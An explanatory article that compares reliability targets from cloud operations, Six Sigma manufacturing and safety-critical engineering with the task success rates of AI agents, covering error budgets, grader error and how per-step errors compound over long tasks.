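# Reliability targets from conventional and safety-critical engineering as yardsticks for AI agents

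## What does a reliability target state, and in what unit?

A reliability target sets how often a system may fail in use, and the unit varies by field. Cloud operators commit to the share of time their service will work. Manufacturers count defects per million opportunities, and some software teams count them per thousand lines of code. Designers of reactor protection systems and aircraft controls work to a probability of failure per use or per hour. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a database, and acting on the results. Developers usually report its performance as the percentage of test tasks it completes.

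An agent's 90% success rate can't be compared directly with a requirement that an airliner's flight controls fail less than once in a billion hours, because the first is a share of tasks and the second is a rate per hour. The agent's failures per hour depend on how long its tasks take. An agent that works without a break and fails 10% of its tasks will fail about once an hour if each task takes six minutes, but about once in fifty hours if each takes five hours.

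The aviation and agent figures differ in which failures they count, as well as in how they treat time. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) describes the aviation figure as applying to catastrophic failures. The agent's 10% failure rate includes every task that did not pass, from a misnamed file to a deleted database. Nobody can tell from the 90% pass rate how many failures were as serious as a deleted database.

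### Failures, faults and what to count them against

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. The cause is a fault, a flaw in a design, program or product, which can lie dormant for years. Once active, a fault produces an error, a wrong state inside the system, which may or may not reach the user. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system follows a wrong specification, which matters for agents because their specification is often a hastily written sentence.

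For example, an agent might book train tickets through a tool whose description gives dates as day/month, although the tool reads them as month/day. This mismatch is a fault. It lies dormant for a trip on 6 June, since 06/06 reads the same either way, but becomes active for 5 June and puts 6 May into the booking. The wrong date in the booking is an error, which leads to a failure if the traveller gets the wrong ticket, but not if the agent notices the date on the confirmation page and corrects it.

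A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of exposure. The exposure unit may be an hour, a step, a task, a line of code or a demand, which is one occasion on which a system has to do its job. Littlewood and Strigini cite requirements of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour for flight controls and $10^{-4}$ per demand for some nuclear reactor protection systems, a level they call relatively modest. The numbers differ by a factor of 100,000, but a protection system acts only when the reactor gets into a potentially dangerous state. If that happens once a year, $10^{-4}$ per demand is $10^{-4}$ per 8,760 hours, or about $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, which is about eleven times the flight-control figure. An agent with the same $10^{-4}$ per demand that handled ten requests an hour would fail about once in a thousand hours.

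People sometimes leave out the units. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which draws on safety engineering, gives the limit for the highest safety integrity level as a bare probability beside aviation's figure per billion flight hours. Incident reports have a worse problem, since they often leave out exposure, meaning how much the system was used. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) suggest measuring exposure for AI systems in miles, task-hours or tool calls. They decline to compute rates from published incidents because the reports rarely record exposure.

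For an agent, somebody also has to decide where a demand begins and ends. One prompt and its reply may do for a narrow service. Settling a billing dispute can take many turns, and then the definition must cover what happens if the customer gives up or the agent passes the case to a person. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adds the operational profile: the mix of demands and conditions a system meets in real use, with their frequencies. For a conventional program that always responds to a given input in the same way, the probability of failure on the next demand is

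$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x P_{op}(x)\, O(x)$$

where $P_{op}(x)$ is the frequency of input $x$ in use and $O(x)$ is 1 if the program fails on $x$ and 0 if it does not. The same system therefore has different reliability for different users. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension set and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resemble the first set nine times in ten would see about 87% correct answers. Reverse the mix and the figure falls to about 59%.

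$O(x)$ also depends on who or what decides that a failure occurred. For agents this is the grader (software testers call it an oracle), which can be a rule, a person or another model. Graders make mistakes. Human raters disagree, and Zhao notes that model judges can favour longer answers or their own output.

Zhao gives an example of a complete reliability claim. It covers a fixed version of a customer-support service and a stated population of customers, and its unit is one billing-dispute conversation. A failure is a severe one, such as materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account data or a false report that the matter is resolved. The assessor must be able to state with 95% confidence that the probability of such a failure is below 2.5%, a threshold Zhao invented for the example. A claim such as "succeeds on 90% of tasks" gives a rate but leaves out the other details.

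### Reliability, availability and safety

Avižienis and colleagues define availability as readiness for correct service, reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A system can have one of these and lack the others. Pan and colleagues cite Air Canada's chatbot, which was running when it gave wrong information about bereavement fares. A payroll program that runs correctly for one hour each month and is off the rest of the time is reliable but has very low availability. An agent that refuses every request does no direct harm but is useless.

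Strictly, "readiness for correct service" would count a wrong answer as downtime, but in practice many operators measure whether the service responds. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies failure rates and mean time between failures (the average running time from one failure to the next) to system status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. Such data record outages and slowdowns, so they are a reasonable basis for claims about the platform but a poor one for claims about the work an agent does on it.

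Safety needs its own analysis because it depends on how severe failures are, and an average hides the rare severe ones. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" in a broad sense that includes safety, but they leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would otherwise look good. For security, the frequencies in an operational profile no longer describe the inputs the system will receive, because an attacker picks the ones that break it.

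### Why software gets a probability

Reliability theory was first developed for things that wear out. Two identical pumps under the same load fail at different times, and engineers call such failures random. Systematic failures come from errors in specification, design or code, and every copy of the product carries those errors. Software does not corrode or wear out, so all of its failures are systematic, and Littlewood and Strigini call it "pure design". A conventional program that fails on an input will fail on it again whenever the internal state and timing are the same, until someone removes the fault.

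Software can have a failure probability even though its faults produce failures deterministically. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish this deterministic process from the sequence of failures that users see, which nobody can predict because nobody knows which inputs will come next or which of them would trigger a fault. (Anyone who knew which inputs triggered a fault would repair it.) If one in 10,000 of the inputs a program receives in use would make it fail, the next request has a $10^{-4}$ chance of failing.

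Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software is either correct or not, and that applying failure rates borrowed from hardware creates unjustified confidence. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run without failure for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. They also point out that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, allows statistical evidence about software, while DO-178C, the aviation software standard, does not assign software a failure rate.

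The leap-year program is a good argument against assuming that every run has the same chance of success. Simple reliability estimates depend on that assumption, so a long record without failures can be badly misleading if some condition of use has not yet occurred. The program is a weaker argument against using probability at all, because an engineer who does not know about the fault is still uncertain on 28 February, and a probability can express that uncertainty. Engineers can therefore sensibly set a numerical target for software, though showing that a program meets it is harder.

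### Why the same request can end differently

Language models lack even the limited determinism of ordinary software. A model produces text in small units called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the output should repeat exactly, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to the servers. Computers round their results as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. In the post's example, eight numbers give 102 different totals. A server handles many users' requests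 in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the order of the additions can change with the batch size. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small shift can change which one is picked. An agent then acts on the changed word, perhaps by opening a different file, and everything it reads there affects its next step. Tools add further variation when they time out or return new data.

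*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds (programs that connect a model to its tools) on the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, running each setting ten times. At temperature zero, one model-scaffold pairing solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the issues, depending on the run. Runs on the same issue often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. All three models were open-weight and well behind the best of 2026, so the size of the spread may differ for stronger models.

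A benchmark's overall score hides much of the change in task results between runs, because tasks that go from pass to fail offset tasks that go from fail to pass. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web software, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed result between two runs of the same coding model at temperature zero.

Studies disagree on how much temperature zero reduces variance. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, treats the reduction as large, with the remaining variation confined to items where two options are almost equally likely. Bjarnason and colleagues found no reduction for their agents, and in some settings an increase. The length of the work probably accounts for much of the difference. A grammar judgement takes a few tokens, while a coding agent has thousands of chances to diverge, and each divergence affects the steps that follow. *SaaS-Bench*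 (2026), which tests agents on business web applications, is consistent with this explanation: scores varied most on tasks that spanned several applications and least on simple operations in one. According to *M-GATE*, some reasoning models do not accept temperature zero.

The formula above must therefore replace the 0 or 1 for each input with a probability $p(x)$ that the agent fails on input $x$. Two agents can then both score 90% but fail differently. One always completes the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other ten, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on every task. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish them with a measure called outcome consistency, the average over tasks of $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of repeated runs on a task that succeed. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. A user can learn which ten tasks not to give the first agent,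 but there is no such set of tasks for the second.

### Nines, powers of ten and five scales

Operators of online services often count nines: 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Safety engineers write the failure share as a power of ten, and $n$ nines equal a failure share of $10^{-n}$. An agent that succeeds on 99.9% of tasks has a failure share of $10^{-3}$, so at 200 tasks a day it would fail about once in five days. A 90% agent has one nine and a failure share of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to nine nines, but the two figures are comparable only if they have the same exposure unit.

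The five scales that engineers most often hold up to AI agents differ in exactly that respect.

| Scale | What it counts | Per what | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime ("nines") | Time in which a service works, or requests it answers | Month or year; sometimes per request | Whether the answers are right, unless the operator checks; whether outages come as one long gap or many short ones |
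| Defects per million opportunities (DPMO, the unit behind Six Sigma) | Departures from what the customer requires | Million opportunities for a defect, as the analyst defines them | How bad each defect is; the chance that a whole item comes out clean |
| Defect density | Faults that people have found in code | Thousand lines of code | Faults nobody has found; how often use triggers each one |
| Safety integrity level (SIL) | Dangerous failures of a safety function | Demand, for functions that act rarely; hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use | Failures that leave the plant safe, such as a needless shutdown |
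| Aviation's one in a billion | Failures of aircraft systems with catastrophic effects | Flight hour | Less severe failures; any failure rate for the software itself |

The last cell of the table matters for the comparison between the agent and the airliner. An agent is software, and DO-178C gives no failure rate for aircraft software that the agent's could be measured against.

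## How do uptime nines and error budgets work, and can an agent have one?

Companies that sell access to language models already publish one of these five numbers, their uptime. The practice comes from online services. Google's site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep the company's services running, wrote the standard account of it. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines three terms. A service level indicator (SLI) is a measurement of one aspect of the service, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service level objective (SLO) is the target for that measurement, for example 99.9%. A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract with users that attaches consequences to the target, usually a rebate or penalty. If missing the target has no explicit consequence, it is an SLO rather than an SLA.

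### What each nine allows

A 99.9% objective allows 43.2 minutes of failure in 30 days (0.1% of 43,200 minutes). A 99.999% objective allows about 5.3 minutes in a year (0.001% of 525,600 minutes).

| Availability | Downtime in 30 days | Downtime in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 days | 36.5 days |
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 3.65 days |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 8.8 hours |
| 99.95% | 21.6 minutes | 4.4 hours |
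| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 5.3 minutes |

These figures assume no planned downtime, as does the availability table in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016). They also measure availability by time, and measuring it by requests can give a very different result. A complete 43-minute outage at three in the morning uses up the month's allowed downtime but may cause very few requests to fail.

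Service contracts set what a provider owes when it misses its uptime target. Under the November 2024 version of Google Cloud's *AlloyDB Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, which covers a database service, a customer gets 10% of the monthly bill back as credit if uptime falls below 99.95%, 25% if it falls below 99%, and 50% if it falls below 95%. In a 30-day month, the 10% band runs from about 22 minutes of downtime to 7.2 hours. Because the credit is a percentage of the bill, it doesn't depend on how many sales the customer lost during the outage. The customer has to ask for the credit within thirty days. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)* also requires log files that show when the downtime occurred, and caps the credits at the amount due for the affected services that month.

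### The error budget, step by step

*Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of a Google workbook, argues that 100% reliability is the wrong target. Each extra nine costs more, and users notice it less because their own networks and devices also fail. A service that had to be perfect could also never change, since new code and settings cause more outages than anything else. Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes.

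The error budget is 100% minus the SLO. A service with a 99.9% objective that receives 3 million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of the budget.

A team can compare incidents by how much of the error budget each one uses. Google's workbook gives the example of a game service with a 97% objective and a budget of 109,897 failed requests over four weeks. A bad release that took four hours to reverse caused 14,066 errors, or 13% of the budget. A database failure that took 20 hours to repair caused about 72,000, or 65%. The database failure happens once in five years, so it uses an average of 13% of a four-week budget per year, while two bad releases a year use 26%. The engineers conclude that the team should fix its release process first.

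The burn rate is the speed at which a service uses its budget:

$$\text{burn rate} = \frac{\text{observed failure share}}{1 - \text{SLO}}$$

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly its full 30 days. With a 99.9% objective, a 1% failure rate is a burn rate of 10 and uses up the budget in three days. A complete outage is a burn rate of 1,000 and uses it up in 43 minutes.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* uses burn rates to decide when to page an engineer. An alert whenever the last ten minutes fall short of the objective would fire too often. Ten minutes at a 0.1% failure share use only 0.02% of the monthly budget, so the alert could fire 144 times a day on a service that still meets its objective. The chapter recommends paging someone when the service uses 2% of its budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket when it uses 10% in three days. One hour is 1/720 of 30 days, so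 using 2% in that time is a burn rate of $0.02 \times 720 = 14.4$. A second check over a shorter window, five minutes for the one-hour alert, stops the page soon after the errors stop.

The last piece is a policy for what the team does when the budget runs out. Under Thurgood's example, a team that has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks halts all releases except security fixes and fixes for top-priority bugs until the service is back within its objective. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must write a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong, and commit to fixing the root cause. The window rolls forward, so a bad day eventually drops out of it. In a worked case from Google Cloud, a service suffers a 50% outage for an hour, nobody can find the cause within a week, and the SREs pause feature releases until the outage is more than 30 days old. Google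 Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows.

### An agent with 200 failures to spend

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a month and its operators set an objective of 98%, which gives it an error budget of 200 failed tasks. At about 333 tasks a day, the permitted 2% is six or seven failures a day. If a change to the agent's instructions raises the failure rate to 20%, the burn rate is 10, the agent fails about 67 tasks a day, and the budget runs out in three days.

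Google's paging rule also works here, up to a point. Two percent of the budget is four failures, and the agent handles about 14 tasks an hour. If failures were independent and the true rate were 2%, four or more would occur in the same hour by chance only about once in ten months, so a page would usually mean that something had gone wrong.

The 2% alert stops working when the objective is too strict or too loose. At 99.9%, the budget is ten failures a month, so each failure uses 10% of it and pages an engineer. Google's chapter describes the same problem for low-traffic services. A service that receives ten requests an hour with a 99.9% objective can fail only seven in 30 days. At 90%, which is closer to what many agents achieve, the budget is 1,000 failures. An agent that failed every task for an hour would use 14 of them, or 1.4%, so the 2% alert could never fire. A team with a loose objective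 has to set its own thresholds.

One of Google's remedies for low traffic is to add artificial requests, which for an agent would be practice tasks with known answers. According to the chapter, these requests cover only a small part of what users ask for, and they hide the problem if they succeed while real requests fail.

These alerts also depend on failures being recorded soon after they happen. A web server records a failed request immediately, but a billing agent's operators may not learn of a wrong refund until the customer complains two weeks later. In that case, the burn rate for the hour of the mistake will have looked normal.

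### Whether the service answered and whether the agent was right

AI companies publish uptime figures for the model service that an agent runs on. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs, the interfaces that other companies' software uses to call its models, for December 2025 to March 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% for the Claude API over the 90 days to 26 August 2026, and 99.38% for Claude Code, its coding agent. Over 90 days, 99.46% means 11.7 hours of downtime. Anthropic's figure for the 90 days to 10 June was lower, at 99.17%, which means about 18 hours of downtime.

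The gap between the two companies is hard to interpret because the figures cover different months and each company does its own counting. OpenAI says that its figures combine all customer tiers, models and error types, and that an individual customer's availability may vary. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026), from a third-party tracker that reads OpenAI's status page, counts the hours in which any incident was open. By that count, the OpenAI API had an open incident for 54% of June 2026 and 1% of August. This is a poor measure of downtime, since an open incident may affect only one minor feature, but it shows how much an uptime figure depends on what the operator counts.

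These outages also cause an agent's tasks to fail. If the agent with 10,000 tasks a month relied on a service with 99.46% uptime and never retried, it would lose about 54 tasks to outages, more than a quarter of its 200 permitted failures. That assumes one brief call per task. Tasks with many calls are more likely to fail, as the next section explains. Retries recover many of the lost tasks if the work can wait.

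Tools also fail. On 12 and 13 November 2026, Anthropic reported that the mail, calendar and search tools connecting Claude to Microsoft 365 had returned errors on many requests for more than 24 hours because of a fault at Microsoft. In a separate incident on 13 November, some scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late and others did not run. An indicator that divides good requests by total requests misses skipped runs, because they produce no requests. For such cases, Google's workbook uses a coverage indicator, the share of scheduled jobs that the system processed.

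None of this measures whether the agent did the right thing. The workbook's game service counts a request as successful if the server's reply does not carry a status code in the 500s, the range for server errors. A refund to the wrong customer would count as a success, because the agent still returns a normal status code.

Google's 2016 chapter lists correctness among the things every system should track, but adds that it is often a property of the data and therefore "usually not an SRE responsibility to meet". That division of labour suits a search engine or a storage system but not an agent, because correct work is most of what the customer wants from an agent. The concern has since grown within Google too. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to safety engineering that starts from major outages in which no component failed. An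 agent's mistakes are often like that, as when the model and the tools all respond but the traveller gets a ticket for the wrong day.

### Success is a judgement

The workbook suggests measuring correctness in an ordinary data pipeline either by feeding in data whose correct output is already known, or by working out the right answer for a sample of real inputs with a separate method that usually takes more resources. For agents, the first method becomes a set of practice tasks and the second becomes a grader that judges real runs. However, a league table of game scores has one right answer, while a billing dispute can be settled in many acceptable ways and in some that only look acceptable.

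The grader's own mistakes then get into the budget. Suppose that 1% of the agent's runs truly fail, and that the grader catches 80% of those failures but also wrongly flags 3% of the good runs. Over 10,000 tasks the counts are:

| | Grader flags a failure | Grader passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run truly failed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Run was good | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 377 | 9,623 | 10,000 |

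The dashboard shows a failure rate of about 3.8%, nearly four times the true rate, and 79% of the flags are false. With a 98% objective, the agent has used half of its 200 permitted failures, but the team believes the agent has used almost twice its budget and freezes releases. Even a perfect agent would appear to fail 3% of its tasks, so no agent could meet the objective with this grader.

A grader that misses failures is more dangerous than one that flags good runs, because nobody investigates when the dashboard shows the target being met. If 3% of 10,000 runs fail and a lenient grader catches half of the failures and flags no good runs, the dashboard shows 150 failures out of a permitted 200, when there were actually 300.

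A team that knows its grader's error rates can correct for them. If $q$ is the failure rate on the dashboard, $s$ the share of true failures that the grader catches and $f$ the share of good runs that it wrongly flags, the true rate is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, this gives $(0.0377 - 0.03)/(0.80 - 0.03) = 0.01$, the true failure rate. But the correction is very sensitive to $f$. The team would calculate a failure rate of 1.6% if it believed the false-flag rate was 2.5%, and 0.35% if it believed it was 3.5%. An error of half a percentage point in $f$ therefore shifts the estimate more than most changes to the agent would. People have to check a sample of the runs that the grader passed as well as those it flagged, but the 20 missed failures are spread over 9,623 passed runs, so a small sample may contain none of them.

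Google's engineers face this problem with the agents that now respond to faults in the company's systems. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes grading in two parts. A language model judges the agent's reasoning and investigation. The final action must match a record that human experts have verified, down to details such as the exact program and version, so a vague suggestion to undo the last release is marked wrong. The paper distinguishes observed precision (how often the agent appears right against labels of mixed quality) from true precision, and people review a varied sample of incidents to connect the two. To keep that review manageable, the system asks the engineer on duty to accept, change or reject a suggested record of the fix as soon as the incident ends.

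This is the best arrangement described here, but it depends on favourable conditions. A fault in a data centre usually has an identifiable fix, and an expert is already looking at it. A company whose agent answers customers would have to pay somebody to examine the agent's faults.

Thurgood's policy does allow for counting errors. A team must work on reliability if the service appeared to meet its objective only because errors were miscategorised, and may continue working on features if miscategorised errors used up budget without affecting any user. These clauses work when miscategorised errors are rare enough for engineers to discuss one by one. In the example above, they would have 297 false flags to discuss every month.

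### A misnamed file and a deleted database

An error budget counts all failures equally. This is a fair approximation for a web service, where a failed request usually changes nothing and the user can try again. But agents act on things outside themselves, and some of their failures have lasting effects. An agent that misnamed 200 files would use up as much of the budget as one that deleted 200 databases.

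The usual reply is to keep several error budgets. Google's workbook recommends sorting requests into classes and setting an objective for each, such as 99.99% for paying customers and 99.9% for free users. It notes that an advertiser's billing request matters more than a phone checking for notifications.

Google's classes depend on the request, which is known before the system acts, but the severity of an agent's failure depends on the outcome. An agent given a harmless-looking request to tidy a folder may delete the only copy of a contract. Sorting tasks in advance by what the agent has permission to do is therefore more useful than sorting them by what they ask for.

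An agent can also have a separate error budget for each kind of outcome. The 200 failures might divide into 180 that the user can fix in a minute, 19 that take up someone's afternoon and one that does lasting harm. An error budget works as usual for the first class, because there are enough failures to calculate a burn rate and it makes sense to accept a few more of them in exchange for faster improvement. The last class has an objective of 99.99% and a budget of one, which the first event uses up. Google's chapter on alerts says of valuable one-off requests that it may make sense to investigate every failure, but that the alert then arrives too late, so the budget becomes a rule for investigating accidents. A month without such a failure also wouldn't prove much about a rate that low, because of the sample size, which a later section discusses.

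Graders for severe failures can at least be simpler. A log can show whether the agent ran a deletion command or sent money, and a rule-based check of the log won't wrongly flag 3% of ordinary runs. The check will miss harms that leave no such trace, such as bad advice.

### When somebody else can change the model

A release freeze works because most outages come from changes and the team controls the changes. An agent's team controls its instructions, its tools and the program around the model, but the provider can change the model or the servers it runs on during a freeze. Even when nobody releases anything, an answer can vary with how busy the servers are, as Thinking Machines found.

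Under Thurgood's policy, a team affected by an outage in another team's service may keep working on features if the other team has frozen its own releases to deal with the problem. Inside one company, both teams follow the same policy, and an executive can settle a dispute between them. A model provider, however, has no obligation to act when a customer's error budget runs out. Teams can partly protect themselves by calling a fixed version of the model, where the provider offers one, and by running the same set of practice tasks every day to catch unannounced changes.

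Freezing releases may also fail to restore the budget even when nothing upstream changes. If an agent fails 3% of its tasks because the model can't do them, it will still fail 3% after a month without releases, and the freeze will never end. For services that likewise can't yet reach the objective their users need, Google's workbook recommends an "aspirational" SLO, which the team tracks without triggering the policy, or a looser objective if customers are happy anyway.

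An agent's operators can also give it less freedom, an option that a web service's operators lack. Google's operations agents already work somewhat like this. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, a separate control system checks each action an agent proposes. If the risk looks high, the system withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and sends the action to an engineer for approval. The risk assessment considers whether the service the agent is repairing is running out of error budget. A team could apply the same idea to the agent's own error budget. Once the agent had used up its allowed failures, a person would approve every refund until the failure rate fell. This takes staff time, but unlike a release freeze, it reduces the harm from failures that no release caused.

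### Putting an outcome target in a contract

The percentages on status pages are measurements, and the cloud contracts above attach money to similar measurements of downtime. A contract that promised a share of correct outcomes would need the same parts, and the indicator would be the hard one. According to Google's 2016 chapter, the parties to an SLA will disagree unless they have an objective way to measure it. A customer can send log files to document downtime, but a contract on outcomes would have to name the grader, specify who checks the grader and how often, and fix the operational profile that the promise covers.

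It would also have to deal with failures discovered after the deadline for claims, and with the provider's interest in a lenient grader and the customer's in a strict one. With the imperfect grader described above, an agent that succeeded 99% of the time would have a measured success rate of 96.2%, so a provider that had promised 98% would owe a credit.

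## What do Six Sigma's defects per million say about work done in many steps?

Under a contract on outcomes, the parties would count whole tasks, but an agent does a task in steps, so its developers need to know how reliable each step has to be. Manufacturers face the same question with products that go through hundreds of operations. Six Sigma, a quality programme that began at Motorola in the 1980s, sets a target of no more than 3.4 defects per million opportunities (DPMO) for each operation.

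A defect is any departure from what the customer requires, and an opportunity is any place where one could occur:

$$\text{DPMO} = \frac{\text{defects}}{\text{units} \times \text{opportunities per unit}} \times 10^6$$

Suppose a factory makes 500 circuit boards with 200 solder joints each, and inspectors find 50 bad joints. Each of the 100,000 joints is an opportunity for a defect, so the rate is 500 defects per million opportunities (DPMO). If each bad joint is on a different board, one board in ten is defective.

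Practitioners then convert DPMO into a sigma level. Sigma is the standard deviation, a measure of how much a process varies around its average. If rods must measure between 99 and 101 mm, and a machine cuts them to an average of 100 mm with a standard deviation of 0.25 mm, the limits are four standard deviations away and the process is at four sigma. Inspectors who have only a count of defects work backwards. They find how far out on a bell-shaped (normal) curve a limit would have to lie for that share of the output to fall beyond it, and add 1.5:

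$$\text{sigma level} = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{\text{DPMO}}{10^6}\right) + 1.5$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the normal curve into a number of standard deviations. The circuit boards are at 3.3 + 1.5 = 4.8 sigma.

### The 1.5-sigma shift

An engineer from Motorola's Government Electronics Group, writing on iSixSigma, credits the idea of Six Sigma to a colleague, Bill Smith, who wanted the company to require 50% design margins on its key product specifications. Engineers usually treat three standard deviations on either side of the average as a process's normal spread, so specification limits at four standard deviations leave a 25% margin and limits at six leave 50%. Smith thought 25% was too little because a process's average typically drifted about 1.5 standard deviations from its target. That drift would leave the average of a four-sigma process only 2.5 standard deviations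 from the nearer limit and raise its defects from 63 to about 6,200 per million.

A six-sigma process that stays centred produces about 0.002 defects per million. If its mean shifts by 1.5 standard deviations, the mean is 4.5 standard deviations from the nearer limit and the process produces 3.4 defects per million, about 1,700 times as many. Six Sigma's figure of 3.4 therefore describes a process at 4.5 standard deviations, which is labelled six sigma because the formula adds 1.5.

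Quality Digest credits P. R. Tadikamalla with showing that different combinations of spread and shift give the same 3.4 defects per million. For example, a five-sigma process whose mean shifts by 0.5 standard deviations ends up 4.5 standard deviations from the nearer limit, as does a six-sigma process that shifts by 1.5.

The iSixSigma account bases the shift on Motorola's analysis of data from many electronic devices, but does not give the data. Himanshu Juneja, who writes on management, calls the shift an industry convention and reports that many statisticians consider it arbitrary. In the readers' comments on Quality Digest, a critic named Burns calls it "blatant nonsense" and cites the statistician Donald Wheeler, while Tom Pyzdek, who defends Six Sigma, replies that Burns has misunderstood it. Processes do drift, so Smith had a reason to want a wider margin, but the shift's weakness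 is that it assumes the same drift for every process. A defect count taken over a long period also includes the drift, so adding 1.5 to the sigma level calculated from that count gives the level the process would have had without drift. Lean Six Sigma Definition's *Motorola Shift*, a practitioners' glossary entry, recommends working on the defect rate itself rather than the sigma level.

That advice suits agents well. An agent's step has no measured quantity, such as a length or voltage, that can lie near a limit, so its sigma level only restates its failure rate. Agents do drift when a provider changes the model or new kinds of users arrive, but there is no reason to expect a drift of 1.5 standard deviations.

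### Multiplying the steps

To work out how many units get through a whole production line, Six Sigma practitioners multiply the yields of the operations, the share of units that pass each one without a defect. The result is the rolled throughput yield:

$$\text{RTY} = Y_1 \times Y_2 \times \dots \times Y_n$$

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any bad step spoils the task, it completes $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of 100-step tasks. About half of its 69-step tasks fail. To complete 99% of 100-step tasks, it would need a success rate per step of $0.99^{1/100}$, or about 100 failures per million steps. That is roughly 5.2 sigma, compared with 3.8 sigma for a 99% success rate per step.

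| Sigma level | Defects per million, process centred | Defects per million, after the 1.5 shift | 100-step tasks with no defect, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,700 | 66,807 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 63 | 6,210 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.57 | 233 | 97.7% |
| 6 | 0.002 | 3.4 | 99.97% |

Even Six Sigma's rate of 3.4 defects per million is too high for very long tasks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, and avoided errors by having the model answer each step several times and taking a vote. The puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so at the Six Sigma rate only about one attempt in 35 would be free of errors.

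### Counting steps or tasks

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps per task and fails one task in five, each time because of a single bad step. In 100 tasks it takes 2,000 steps, of which 20 are bad. That is 10,000 DPMO per step, or 3.8 sigma, but 200,000 DPMO per task, or 2.3 sigma. If its developers counted five opportunities for a defect in each step, because a typical tool call has five fields to fill in, the score would be 2,000 DPMO, or 4.4 sigma, although the agent would still fail 20 of the 100 tasks.

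General references on Six Sigma also disagree on whether the target counts defects per opportunity or per unit. IEEE's topic page *Six Sigma* defines it as 3.4 defects per million opportunities, while Boslaugh (2024), in *Six Sigma*, gives it as 3.4 per million units of output. If each joint on a 200-joint board counts as an opportunity, the first definition allows about 680 bad boards per million, compared with 3.4 under the second.

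Counting by step also rewards an agent for taking more steps. If the agent above added 20 harmless file reads to each task, its DPMO would fall by half. Repeated failures can also add steps, stretching a task of 20 operations to 80, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. If a grader marks only the original mistake as a defect, an agent that takes 80 steps has a quarter of the DPMO of one that makes the same mistake and stops after 20. Developers can use a per-step rate to compare versions of one agent if they keep the definition of a step fixed, but they need the rate per task to compare different agents.

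### Are the steps independent?

The product rule is exact only under certain conditions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it assuming that every step has the same chance of success regardless of what came before, and that a single error fails the task.

A low score on a long task is weak evidence that errors compound, though people often cite it as such, because the product rule can match almost any score if the accuracy per step is chosen to fit. *Less Is More* (2026) compares ways of using language models to answer questions about program code. An agent that took 4.8 steps on average got 25% of answers right, while another method got 58%. The paper notes that 90% accuracy per step would give about 59% overall and calls this consistent with the gap, though it adds that the experiments did not isolate the effect. But 59% is far above the agent's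 25%, which would require 75% accuracy per step under the product rule. Testing whether errors compound requires examining the individual steps.

Sinha and colleagues used a deliberately simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number beside each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But the best of these models, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, 86% of its runs would have been free of errors at that point.

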